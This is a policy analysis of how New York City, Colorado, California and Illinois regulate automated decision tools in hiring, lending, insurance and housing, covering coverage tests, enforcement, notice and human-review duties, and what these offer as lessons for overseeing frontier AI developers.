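# What state rules on automated decisions in insurance, hiring, lending and housing show about governing frontier AI

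## What the rules require and what they may reveal

New York City and several US states regulate software that helps businesses decide who gets a job, a loan, an insurance policy or an apartment. Lawmakers wrote some of these rules for such software, and agencies now also apply older civil rights, consumer and insurance laws to it. Some states have since passed laws on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, but nobody yet knows how well a state can oversee these companies. The rules on automated decisions offer some evidence, because state and city agencies have already had to interpret them and enforce them against private firms.

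### One applicant

Suppose a woman in Queens applies online for a job in Manhattan. The employer uses screening software bought from a vendor to score her résumé. The recruiter looks only at the scores and interviews the applicants with the highest ones, who do not include her.

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies here, and it puts its duties on the employer, not the vendor. The employer may use the software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is on the employer's website. At least ten business days before using the software, the employer must also tell the candidate that it will be used and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each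 later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

None of this shows whether her rejection was fair. Local Law 144 does not require the software to achieve any particular audit result, so an employer who publishes a bad result and gives proper notice has complied. If she thinks the software discriminated against her, she has to rely on older discrimination law, in court or through the city's Commission on Human Rights. If the recruiter had given her work experience as much weight as the score, Local Law 144 would not have covered the software. An outsider who finds no audit on the employer's website cannot tell whether the law did not apply or the employer broke it, a problem researchers call null compliance.

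The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) will give a job applicant in Denver different protections when it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Within 30 days of rejecting her, the employer must explain in plain language what part the software played. She can then ask the employer to correct wrong personal data and to have a person reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties. The law does not require anyone to audit the software for bias.

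### The basic terms

An automated decision tool is software that produces a score, ranking or recommendation that a firm uses in deciding about a person. The deployer is the employer, insurer, lender or landlord that makes the decision. The developer is the firm that builds the tool or the model beneath it. The tool and the model can come from different firms, because a vendor can build its product on a general-purpose model, such as one of the models behind ChatGPT, that can do many kinds of tasks and wasn't designed specifically for hiring. Three companies then contribute to the applicant's score, and the one that built the general-purpose model may not know that the vendor's product exists.

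Colorado's statute covers "consequential decisions", which are roughly decisions about whether and on what terms a person gets work, credit, insurance, housing or a similar good. New York City regulates automated employment decision tools (AEDTs). Colorado and California both regulate automated decision-making technology (ADMT), but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they define it differently. Colorado's statute covers a tool if its output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome. California's privacy rules apply only if a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. A human counts as involved only if they understand the output, review it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. A tool whose scores a recruiter reviews in this way could therefore fall under Colorado's statute but not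 California's privacy rules.

Much of the law on discrimination by software is based on disparate impact. A rule or tool that is neutral on its face has a disparate impact if it leads to much worse outcomes for a protected group, such as a race or sex, even if nobody intended it. Local Law 144 measures this with an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In the example the city's consumer department published with its rule, 412 of 797 white applicants (52 percent) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44 percent) move forward, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests disparate impact.

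### New statutes and older law

Legislators wrote Local Law 144 and Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 for automated decisions. The Colorado law replaced a broader act that the state repealed before it took effect. In California, the privacy agency adopted similar rules, which won final approval in September 2025, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). These newer rules mostly prescribe procedures: auditing the tool, telling people about it, explaining rejections and keeping records. An inspector can check compliance with them without proving that anyone suffered discrimination.

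Older law forbids an outcome, whatever technology produced it. The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) describes regulations that clarify how existing civil rights law applies to automated tools, without creating a separate regime for AI. An employer can break that law by using a tool that harms applicants because of race, sex or disability, and must keep the tool's data for at least four years. Manatt's *California Regulates AI In The Workplace* notes that the regulations cover employers with as few as five workers. Proving a violation of older law is harder than proving that a web page is missing, but such a case addresses the harm itself.

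Illinois mixed the two approaches. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that House Bill 3773 amended the state's Human Rights Act to prohibit AI use that has a discriminatory effect, ban the use of zip codes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait, and require employers to tell workers about AI. Connecticut will add notice requirements in October 2027.

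The newer statutes do not displace the older ones. In Colorado, complying with Senate Bill 26-189 is no defense to a discrimination claim, and a court hearing such a claim must divide fault between developer and deployer according to each one's share. But the new act contains no discrimination duties of its own. In *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, Levi and Ghaemmaghami pointed out that legislators dropped the earlier act's duty of care against algorithmic discrimination and its yearly impact assessments.

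| Rule and field | Who must do what | Who enforces it | Penalty | Status in December 2026 | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York City, Local Law 144: hiring and promotion | Employers and employment agencies: yearly independent bias audit, public summary, notice to candidates | Department of Consumer and Worker Protection | Up to $500 at first, then $500 to $1,500 per violation | In force; enforcement began in July 2023 | City of New York; Washington Legal Foundation |
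| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189: employment, lending, housing, insurance and other fields | Developers: documentation for deployers. Deployers: notice, explanation of adverse outcomes, data correction, human review | Attorney general | Up to $20,000 per violation, usually after 60 days to fix it | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Colorado General Assembly; Levi and Ghaemmaghami |
| Colorado, insurance code section 10-3-1104.9: insurance | Insurers: no unfair discrimination through external consumer data, algorithms or predictive models | Insurance commissioner | Set by insurance law | In force | Colorado General Assembly |
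| California, privacy regulations: employment, lending, housing and other fields | Larger businesses and those that trade heavily in personal data: notice, access to information, and an opt-out or human appeal | California Privacy Protection Agency | Set by the state's privacy act | Duties on automated decisions start January 1, 2027 | California Privacy Protection Agency; Zweifel-Keegan |
| California, civil rights regulations: employment | Employers: no discrimination through automated tools; four years of records | Civil Rights Department | Set by civil rights law | In force since October 2025 | California Civil Rights Council |
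| Illinois, House Bill 3773: employment | Employers: no AI use with discriminatory effect; notice to employees | Department of Human Rights | Set by the Human Rights Act | In force since January 2026; the agency has postponed its rules on notice | Washington Legal Foundation |

External consumer data, in the insurance row, means data from outside the insurance application, such as credit or purchase records.

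Local Law 144 is a city law, but it belongs in this comparison of state rules because it has the longest enforcement record of the rules written for automated decisions, and because the New York State Comptroller has audited its first two years of enforcement.

The state rules cover insurance and lending less fully than the table suggests. Colorado treats an insurer that is subject to the insurance code section as compliant with Senate Bill 26-189 in its insurance business, and a lender can meet the new notice duties with the notices that federal credit law already requires, if those contain the same information. Wyrick Robbins' *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision Making Technology Regulations* explained that California's privacy act does not apply to personal information already governed by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a financial privacy law, which takes many lending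 decisions out of the state's rules. So older and sector-specific laws still set most of the rules for lenders and insurers. New Jersey may go further. Brodner's (2026) *NJ lawmakers weigh new limits on AI use in business decisions* reported that an Assembly committee advanced bills on tenant screening, mortgage lending and insurance claims in November, though none is law yet.

Colorado's row is also less settled than it looks, because the rules are still being written. The state's attorney general has to adopt them by January 1, 2027, the day the act takes effect, and filed a first draft in August, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The office told businesses that it would at first concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected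 in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the statement does not bind the office later and gives firms nothing concrete to base their plans on.

### Who does the enforcing

The agencies in the table start from very different positions. An insurance commissioner licenses insurers, so the commissioner knows which firms to supervise and deals with them year after year. An attorney general is the state's chief lawyer and enforces consumer protection law against businesses in general, mostly by investigating and suing. Colorado's attorney general has no list of the firms that use automated decision tools, and the new act covers deployers of every size, including nonprofits, in seven fields from education to public benefits. The legislature gave the office $46,190 for this work in the first fiscal year, assuming it would need four-tenths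 of one additional employee.

Civil rights agencies, such as California's Civil Rights Department, take complaints from people who believe they were discriminated against. This works badly when applicants never learn that software scored them, which is one reason the newer statutes require notice. New York City gave Local Law 144 to a consumer agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which has acknowledged that its technical expertise is limited. The department can ask the city's technology office for help. Citing the Comptroller's audit, the Washington Legal Foundation reported that the department did not do so consistently when deciding whether a tool was an automated employment decision tool (AEDT). California's privacy agency is a more specialized consumer regulator.

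### The argument for a testbed

These agencies may offer lessons for governing frontier AI because the work is similar even though the technology differs. Whoever oversees frontier developers has to define which companies and models a law covers. They also have to obtain technical information that firms regard as a trade secret, decide whose tests to trust, find violations that nobody reports, and win cases against companies with more money and engineers than the government. State agencies have done these tasks for hiring tools and insurance models, or are about to.

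Colorado requires developers to keep version identifiers and change logs, and to tell deployers about any update likely to change how a tool performs. A frontier regulator would want much the same records, since a test result is of little use if the company has since changed the model. Local Law 144 bars people from auditing a tool if they helped build or distribute it, or have a financial interest in its vendor. Outside testing of frontier models raises the same question of independence.

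The opponents overlap too. In April 2026 xAI, the frontier developer that makes the general-purpose model Grok, sued to stop Colorado's earlier act, which covered hiring and lending, and the federal government moved to intervene. Levi and Ghaemmaghami called this the first time federal authorities had joined a challenge to a state AI law. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the suit might also delay the replacement act.

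An agency that struggles to establish whether employers have posted a required audit on their websites may also struggle to judge a developer's account of how it controls a dangerous model. This inference is weaker than it seems, because Local Law 144 may reach thousands of employers, while there are only a handful of frontier developers, all well known. A state could therefore fail to enforce the audit requirement for reasons that would not arise in overseeing frontier developers.

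### The main doubt

Discrimination in hiring or lending is frequent and measurable, while the harms that worry people most about frontier models, such as help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack, are rare and severe. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) cites the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology, which defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how serious its consequences are. Two risks can be equally large by that definition and still need quite different methods of oversight.

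The city's worked example shows how much frequent decisions help an auditor detect a disparity. With 797 white and 390 Black applicants, the eight-percentage-point gap in selection rates is about 2.6 standard errors. If the tool's underlying selection rate were the same for both groups, chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. An auditor can learn this from one year of ordinary data.

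A clean record is much weaker evidence of safety when the harm is rare. If a harm has not occurred in n independent trials, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. A thousand uses without a disaster are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 1,000, which would be intolerable if the disaster might kill many people. A regulator has to judge the developer's precautions instead.

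Errors in hiring are also easier to undo, at least in part. Colorado can give a firm 60 days to fix a violation because a late notice still has some value and a person can reconsider a rejection. Once an attacker has used a dangerous AI capability, no one can undo its release.

The doubt applies most to outcome tests and to complaints as a way to find violations, since both need many affected people. It applies much less to the wording of a threshold, an agency's access to documents, or a statute's chances of surviving a lawsuit. Those depend more on the law, the budget and the firm than on how often the harm occurs.

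### Six tasks, and what would count as success

Enforcement totals are a poor measure of how these rules are doing. From January 2028 Colorado's attorney general must report each year how many actions the office filed and how many chances it gave firms to fix a violation. A low number could mean that firms comply or that the office is not looking. It is more useful to ask, task by task, what a working rule would achieve:

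- **Deciding who is covered.** People who know the facts about a tool agree on whether the rule applies, and a firm cannot escape by describing the tool's role differently while using it as before.
- **Getting information.** The agency or the affected person learns something they can act on, such as a wrong entry in a credit file or the version of the model that produced a score, and learns it in time.
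- **Testing tools.** The test gives a different result for a discriminatory tool than for a fair one, someone without a stake in the product runs it, and a bad result has consequences.
- **Finding violations.** The agency catches most of what a careful outside reviewer would catch in the same sample of firms, and does not depend on complaints to do it.
- **Bringing cases.** A case changes what the firm does, and it reaches the company that caused the problem even when that is the vendor or the maker of the underlying model.
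- **Keeping the rule in force.** The duties that made the rule useful survive lawsuits, complaints about cost, repeal bills and preemption (the overriding of state law by federal law), and the agency still has the staff to enforce them.

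## Deciding which tools and firms are covered

An employer in New York City must decide for itself whether its screening software is an automated employment decision tool (AEDT). The answer depends partly on how the software works and partly on how the employer uses the result, which outsiders can rarely see.

### New York City's test

The technical requirements are fairly easy to meet. Under the final rule New York City adopted in 2023, the software must make a prediction or classification, and a computer must have helped to identify the inputs and how much each one counts. A model trained on past hiring decisions qualifies, but a manager's own rule that rejects everyone without a nursing license does not, however many people it rejects. The software must also produce a simple output, such as a score, tag, ranking or recommendation, so the law doesn't cover a program that only transcribes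 interviews. It also doesn't cover a program that searches a database for people to approach, because the rule defines a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position.

The employer's own conduct leaves more room for argument. The 2021 statute covers software that an employer uses "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rule defines that phrase as any of three arrangements:

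- The employer relies on the output alone.
- The employer considers other criteria too, but gives the output more weight than any other single criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgment.

Suppose a hotel and a department store in Manhattan license the same résumé-scoring model. In deciding whom to hire, the hotel gives the model's score 50 percent of the weight, work experience 30 percent and an interview 20 percent. The store gives the score 30 percent, and experience and the interview 35 percent each. A woman who applies to both gets the same score. Local Law 144 requires the hotel, but not the store, to have a bias audit, publish a summary and notify her. In *Null Compliance*, the first large study of how employers responded to the law, Wright and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the same tool can be covered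 at one employer and not at another.

The store could still fall under the law, depending on how it uses the score. If it rejects everyone who scores below 40 before anyone reads the rest of their application, it relies on the score alone at that stage. If a manager uses the score to reverse a recruiter's favorable opinion, that counts as overruling the recruiter.

The weight condition produces some odd results because it compares the score with each other criterion separately. The law covers a score weighted at 20 percent alongside eight criteria at 10 percent each, but not a score weighted at 45 percent alongside an interview at 55 percent. The rule's definitions also don't specify what counts as a single criterion. An employer that weights the score at 40 percent, experience at 30 and education at 30 is covered, but it could combine experience and education into "qualifications" at 60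 percent and argue that it no longer is, even though it would hire the same people.

Official weights can also understate a tool's influence. Suppose an employer averages the software's score with ratings from two interviewers, all out of 10. If the interviewers give everyone a 7 or an 8 while the software's scores run from 0 to 10, the two interviews together can move a candidate's average by at most two-thirds of a point, while the software can move it by more than three points. The software largely decides who gets the job, but it has only a third of the weight and the law does not cover it.

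### A compliance rate without a violation rate

About five months after enforcement began in July 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and check 391 employers. The students found audit reports for 18 employers (4.6 percent) and notices for 13 (3.3 percent). The researchers thought these rates were surprisingly low because surveys suggested that hiring software was widespread, although nobody had a reliable count of the employers that used it.

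They gave seven possible reasons why a document might be missing. The table adds what each would mean under the statute.

| Possible reason | Position under Local Law 144 |
| --- | --- |
| The employer does not use an AEDT | No duty |
| It uses one but does not know about the law | Breach; the statute has no exception for ignorance |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Lawful if it is right, a breach if it is wrong |
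| It accepts that the law applies and is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Breach if it uses the tool in the meantime |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to limit its legal risk | Breach if it uses the tool |
| It sends notices by email or post | Lawful, but this explains only a missing notice |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Probably lawful if they are on its website and open to the public |

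The students had no legal power to make an employer say which reason applied, so the researchers could only record a missing document as "null compliance".

The study doesn't show how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool, so it can't establish how many of those covered broke the audit requirement. If *c* employers used one, including all 18 that published audits, the violation rate is (*c* − 18)/*c*. That rate is zero if *c* is 18, 55 percent if it is 40, 91 percent if it is 200, and 95 percent if all 391 used a covered tool. Some of the 18 may not have used a covered tool, because a cautious employer might publish an audit that the law doesn't require.

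Checking 39,100 websites would give a more precise compliance rate but leave *c* unknown, because finding it requires seeing software contracts and how recruiters use the scores. An agency with access to both could find *c*, but the researchers noted that the law gave the city's consumer department no power to investigate proactively and relied on complaints. They knew of no complaints at the time.

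### How a firm stays outside the rule

The easiest way to avoid coverage is to describe the score as one factor among many. An employer can write a policy telling recruiters to consider the whole application and give no factor more weight than the rest. If recruiters do that, the employer has lawfully avoided the law, but if they simply follow the score, the law applies despite the policy. The employer may not know which of these its recruiters do. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter on the recruiting business, recalled that in 20 years nobody had asked recruiters to show how they chose a candidate, and that firms had measured only how fast they did it.

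An employer can also take a tool outside the law by having a person approve every rejection, if that person considers other information and gives something else at least as much weight as the tool's score. But a recruiter who approves 200 rejections in ten minutes spends three seconds on each, which is too little time to weigh anything besides the score. As far as Wright and colleagues could tell, no vendor sold a tool that fully replaced human discretion in hiring, so almost every dispute about coverage would concern how much a tool assists a person.

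An employer that uses a covered tool cannot lawfully keep its audit private, so not publishing differs from the other two cases. People outside the firm, though, cannot tell which of the three they are seeing.

These cases call for different responses. An agency can inform employers that have never heard of the law, but it needs inspections and penalties for those that knowingly break it. Only a different definition would cover an employer that has really reduced the weight it gives the score. It isn't obvious that lawmakers should want one, because the software now has less effect on that employer's applicants.

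### The penalty against the lawsuit

Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day for 365 days. On a strict reading of the statute, the maximum for an employer with one violation a day is slightly lower, at $546,500, because the penalty is at most $500 for the first violation and $1,500 for each of the other 364. The statute also sets a minimum of $500 for each later violation, so a full year of unlawful use should cost at least $182,000.

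The real maximum penalty is uncertain because the statute does not fully define a single violation. Wright and colleagues observed that it doesn't specify whether to count by system, applicant or job posting. The statute does count each day of unlawful use, and each failure to give a candidate a required notice, as a separate violation. An employer that failed to notify 1,000 candidates over a year might therefore owe nearly $1.5 million for the notices alone. But it is unclear whether using one unaudited tool for 20 job postings on the same day is one violation or 20.

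An employer has to weigh these penalties against the legal risk of publishing an audit. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission would normally need to pursue a complaint to learn how a private employer's tool treats different groups, but a published audit makes that information available to the commission and to any plaintiff's lawyer. Wright and colleagues noted that a discrimination case could cost far more than the city's penalties, and that no federal body had promised to protect employers who published audits under a local law.

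Suppose, using invented numbers, that an employer sees a 5 percent chance each year that the city will impose the full $546,500, and that a discrimination suit would cost it $5 million. Its expected penalty for not publishing is about $27,300 a year, so publishing is more expensive once it raises the yearly chance of a suit by more than about 0.55 percentage points. Publishing a good audit result might not raise that chance, but publishing a bad one could easily raise it by more than that. Employers with the worst results therefore have the strongest reason not to publish, which may be part of why nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8.

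A private audit with bad results could also be used against an employer if an applicant sued, so an employer that reasons this way may prefer never to test the tool. Wright and colleagues call this deliberate ignorance and compare it with cases in environmental policy and public health, where firms have tried to prevent or evade research that might expose them to legal risk.

Larger penalties would give employers that know they are covered more reason to comply. They would do little about the hotel in the earlier example, which can avoid being covered by cutting the score's weight from 50 percent to 30. If anything, larger penalties would give the hotel more reason to make that cut.

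### Colorado's presumption

Colorado uses a much wider definition. Senate Bill 26-189 covers technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person. Littler's *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law* points out that this isn't limited to AI and includes tools employers have used for many years. The main limit is that the output must materially influence the decision, which under the statute means it must be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome. According to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, this is a stricter test than the one in the earlier Colorado act, which required only that a system assist a decision and be capable of altering it.

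Coverage then depends on what counts as trivial. In August the Colorado Department of Law, which is the attorney general's office, asked the public to choose between two standards in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Under Standard 1, which used the ordinary meaning of the word, a factor was trivial if its effect was trifling or incidental, but not just because other factors mattered more. Standard 2 treated any factor that was not "substantial" as trivial, and allowed a firm to argue that other information had played a significantly larger role.

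The choice between the two standards could decide whether the department store's score is covered. The score has 30 percent of the weight, which is not trivial, so Standard 1 would cover it. Under Standard 2, the store could argue that the other 70 percent outweighs the score. Standard 2 compares the score with all the other information together, so it might in some cases cover less than New York City's test does. For example, the score with 20 percent of the weight beside eight smaller criteria meets the city's test, but a Colorado firm could call it trivial under Standard 2.

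Under both standards, the department would presume material influence if the tool produced a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output about the person, the decision-maker reviewed it before or during the decision, and the decision was consistent with it. The firm could rebut the presumption with evidence. Under Standard 1, it could show, for instance, that the decision-maker had recorded a judgment before seeing the score. Under Standard 2, it would need to show that someone with the knowledge and authority to decide had independently reviewed other substantial information.

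By October the department had chosen Standard 2 and put the presumption in draft Rule 6.1. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the choice but objected to the condition about consistency, arguing that it treats correlation as causation. A trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as an accurate tool triggers the presumption, so in the Chamber's view the rule penalizes accuracy and gives firms less reason to have people review decisions. The Chamber wanted the attorney general to replace the condition with a test of whether the reviewer had the authority and knowledge to decide and had looked at other information. It also wanted the rules to exempt fixed cutoffs that people set in advance.

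The Chamber is right that agreement proves little. If the software and a recruiter each independently reject 80 percent of applicants, they will agree on 68 percent of applicants by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). But the draft applied the presumption only if the decision-maker had also reviewed the output, and it let the firm rebut the presumption. Only the firm can know what else the recruiter read. The Chamber's claim about incentives is weaker, because the firm needs a documented human review for its rebuttal.

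Consumer groups thought the draft was too lenient. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which filed joint comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in October 2026, called the rules a positive step. But its counsel, Kara Williams, testified that many of them would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm. She was criticizing the draft as a whole, not directly answering the Chamber on Rule 6.1.

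The attorney general adopted rules on November 19, but they are not yet final. Staney reports that the presumption, now in Rule 6.2, applies when a tool produces a score, ranking or similar output about a person and the deployer reviews it before or during the decision. Staney does not mention a requirement that the decision match the output, and lists a decision that went against the output among the evidence a firm can use to rebut the presumption. If the attorney general did drop that requirement, the presumption is now wider than in October, and the Chamber got the deletion it requested but not the narrower test it wanted.

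In a hiring example from the adopted rules, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. An employer whose manager hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it. The evidence can include whether the reviewer had enough time, so the three-second approval would be hard to defend.

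This solves part of New York City's problem. An investigator who learns that a recruiter saw the score does not have to reconstruct how much it counted, because the employer has to produce that evidence. But an applicant who receives no notice from a Colorado employer still can't tell whether the employer used no tool, kept its tool outside the law or ignored its duties. Null compliance remains for everyone except the attorney general, who cannot enforce the act for now. Staney notes that a court order in xAI's lawsuit has paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

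### California's two definitions

California's privacy regulations cover a tool only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Colorado's Standard 2 relies on much the same facts as California's conditions for human involvement, but uses them as evidence against a presumption. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) cited California's test when it asked Colorado to raise its threshold, which the group called significantly lower.

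The regulations also leave out many firms. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a business is covered only if it has about $28 million in annual revenue, processes the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing it. An outsider can check a firm's revenue more easily than how much weight a score carried in a decision, which is one attraction of the revenue and computing thresholds in frontier laws.

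The state's civil rights regulations use a far broader definition. As quoted by the law firm Seyfarth, it includes any computational process that "facilitates human decision making" about an employment benefit. The same hiring tool can therefore fall under one of the state's definitions and not the other.

| Rule | A recruiter takes the top names on a ranked list and reads nothing else | The score counts equally with two interviewers' ratings | Source |
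| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Covered | Not covered, unless the employer uses the score to overrule the interviewers | City of New York |
| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | Covered | Presumed covered if the decision-maker saw the score; the employer can rebut this | Colorado Department of Law; Staney |
| California, privacy regulations | Covered if the business meets a size or data threshold | Not covered if a qualified person reviews all the information and can change the decision | Zweifel-Keegan |
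| California, civil rights regulations | Covered | Covered | Seyfarth |

### Broad or narrow

The main argument for a narrow definition is cost. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* warned that the state's definitions could cover a broad range of ordinary business activity. The warning has some merit, because Colorado covers small firms and old software, and its attorney general has funding for less than half of one additional employee. A definition that covers nearly every firm gives such an office more than it can supervise.

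Colorado lists exclusions. The August draft left out tools that people use solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft or route information for human review. These exclusions still leave borderline cases. A recruiter might ask a general-purpose model to summarize 50 résumés and read only the summaries. The model gives no scores, but what the summaries mention could decide who gets an interview. The draft counted any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" as an inference, so the exclusion might not cover a summary that called an applicant unreliable, though it probably would cover one that left out her best job.

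How broad a definition should be also depends on the duty that comes with it. California's civil rights regulations can use a very broad one because they forbid discrimination, and an employer whose tool does not discriminate has little to do beyond keeping records. Local Law 144 requires a yearly audit from every covered employer, whether or not anyone has suffered harm, so a broad definition would be expensive. Colorado's main duties, notice and explanation, probably cost less than an audit for each tool. A firm wrongly covered by Colorado's presumption does some unnecessary paperwork, but a narrow test could wrongly exclude a firm whose rejected applicants may then never learn that software scored them.

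On this reasoning, Colorado's approach looks better than New York City's for notice and explanation. It relies on whether the decision-maker saw the output, which an investigator can establish, and leaves the harder question of whether the output influenced the decision to the firm, which holds the evidence. Its weakness is that Standard 2 lets a firm win that argument with a well-documented review, even if the review changed nothing.

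Neither approach reveals which employers use these tools. New York City could learn this by requiring every employer that scores applicants with software to say so publicly and, if it believes the law does not apply, to explain why. Some employers would still give false answers, but researchers could then estimate how many employers are missing from the study by Wright and colleagues, and an inspector would have a specific statement to check.

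## Giving people notice, reasons and human review

Under the act the Colorado General Assembly passed in May 2026, an employer that accepts that the law covers its screening software must give each applicant notice. If it rejects an applicant, it must also give her an explanation and a chance to challenge the result. The attorney general's rules supply much of the detail.

### One refusal in Denver

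Suppose an employer in Denver scores a woman's application with such software and rejects her on February 1, 2027. Before using the score, the employer had to give clear and conspicuous notice that software would play a part. A prominent statement near the "apply" button, or a link to one, is enough, so the employer didn't have to address the notice to her.

California's privacy regulations require more at this stage. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the notice must cover the kinds of personal information that affect the output, whether the output is the only factor in the decision, what the human reviewer does, and how the business would decide about someone who opts out. But an employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the tool only to assess a person's ability to do the job and the tool works without unlawful discrimination.

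The Denver employer has 30 days, until March 3, to explain the software's part in the rejection and tell the applicant about her rights. The act doesn't expressly require it to give reasons, but the attorney general's office added that duty in the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). Under the draft, a firm had to state its principal reasons specifically. "Internal standards or policies" was too vague, but "credit score and length of employment" was acceptable. The firm also had to disclose any score that was a principal reason, so a landlord who doubled a tenant's deposit because of a risk score of 82 out of 100 would have had to tell the tenant the score and the data behind it. A firm that couldn't explain how its tool had influenced a decision was in breach, however complex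 the model was.

The applicant can also ask for the name, version and developer of the software, and for the types and sources of the data it used. Staney reports that the adopted rules give the employer 15 days to answer. The October draft required firms to name each source, down to the particular data broker or school, and presumed that they knew where their vendors got the data. Crenshaw objected for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the statute lists "types, categories, and sources", and that listing categories would be pointless if firms had to name every source. That argument is weak, because an applicant who is told only "public records" can't tell which court has confused her with someone else. The Chamber's practical objection is better, because an employer may not know where a broker bought its data.

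Next, the applicant can correct factual errors, but not opinions, predictions or scores. If the software gave her 41 points because it recorded two years of experience instead of seven, she can correct the years of experience but not the score. Under the August draft, she could then have the employer repeat the decision with the right data. If the employer had obtained the data from someone else and had no documents to support it, her word would have been enough to establish the error.

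Finally, she can ask for a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must look at relevant primary evidence, and must not default to the software's output. According to Staney, the adopted rules give the employer 10 days to confirm her request and 45 to complete the review, and forbid using AI to assist in the review. The same two periods appeared in August, and AFSA, a lenders' trade group, noted in its comment letter *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026) that they matched those in California's privacy act.

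The value of this right could depend on what counts as commercially reasonable. The factors in the August draft were the harm, whether it was reversible, the firm's size and the cost of a review, and the firm had the burden of proof. The draft included a presumption that a review was reasonable after a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. Its example was housing, and it is unclear whether one lost job would qualify.

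If the applicant waits for each answer before taking the next step, and the employer uses all the time it is allowed, she gets the review result on May 2, 90 days after the rejection (30 + 15 + 45). Under the August draft, firms were to suspend the outcome during a review "where possible", but few employers will hold a job open for three months. A late review is more useful to a borrower or a tenant who can wait, since a lender can still make the loan and a large landlord may have another apartment.

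The employer must keep records for at least three years after the decision, but the statute leaves their contents fairly open. In August the Colorado Department of Law wanted each review file to show who did the review and when, what evidence was available, whether the reviewer overrode the output, and why.

The act has several exceptions. A firm can withhold trade secrets if it tells the applicant so, and it doesn't have to reveal anything that would compromise legally required fraud prevention or security programs. Schools can use the procedures they already have under federal education privacy law. Most of the act doesn't apply to health insurers and providers that federal health privacy law covers, except when they act as employers.

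### Fifty years of credit notices

Lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Its main regulation, Regulation B, generally gives a lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that refuses must send an adverse action notice, which either gives specific reasons or tells the applicant how to request them. The lender can't just cite "internal standards or policies" or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles someone refused because of a credit report to learn which agency supplied it and to get a free copy.

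A lender can use its federal notice to meet Colorado's duties, so the state's law matters more where no federal notice is due. In an example from the August draft, a bank's software sends a customer's overdue card debt to collections. The bank gives no federal notice of that decision, so it must give a Colorado one. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported that the adopted definition of financial services expressly includes loan servicing and debt collection.

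Regulation B comes with sample forms on which a lender can tick common reasons for refusal, such as income or length of employment. The official commentary says the lender can choose which reasons to report by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just qualified, and picking the factors on which she fell furthest short. This comparison works well for a traditional scorecard, which adds up separate points for each factor. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

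A standard list of reasons for denying credit can fail with a newer model because it may not include the factor that mattered. Suppose a lender requires a score of 660 and an applicant gets 640. Compared with people who just qualified, she lost 5 points for her short time in her job and 15 for her pattern of card purchases. The lender's form has a box for employment but none for purchases, so the lender ticks employment. She waits a year and gains 5 points, but is still 15 short of the required score.

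In a 2023 circular, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that they must write their own reasons for refusing someone if the sample reasons don't accurately describe why they did so. It said "purchasing history" would be too general a reason if a lender had cut a customer's credit because of particular spending behavior.

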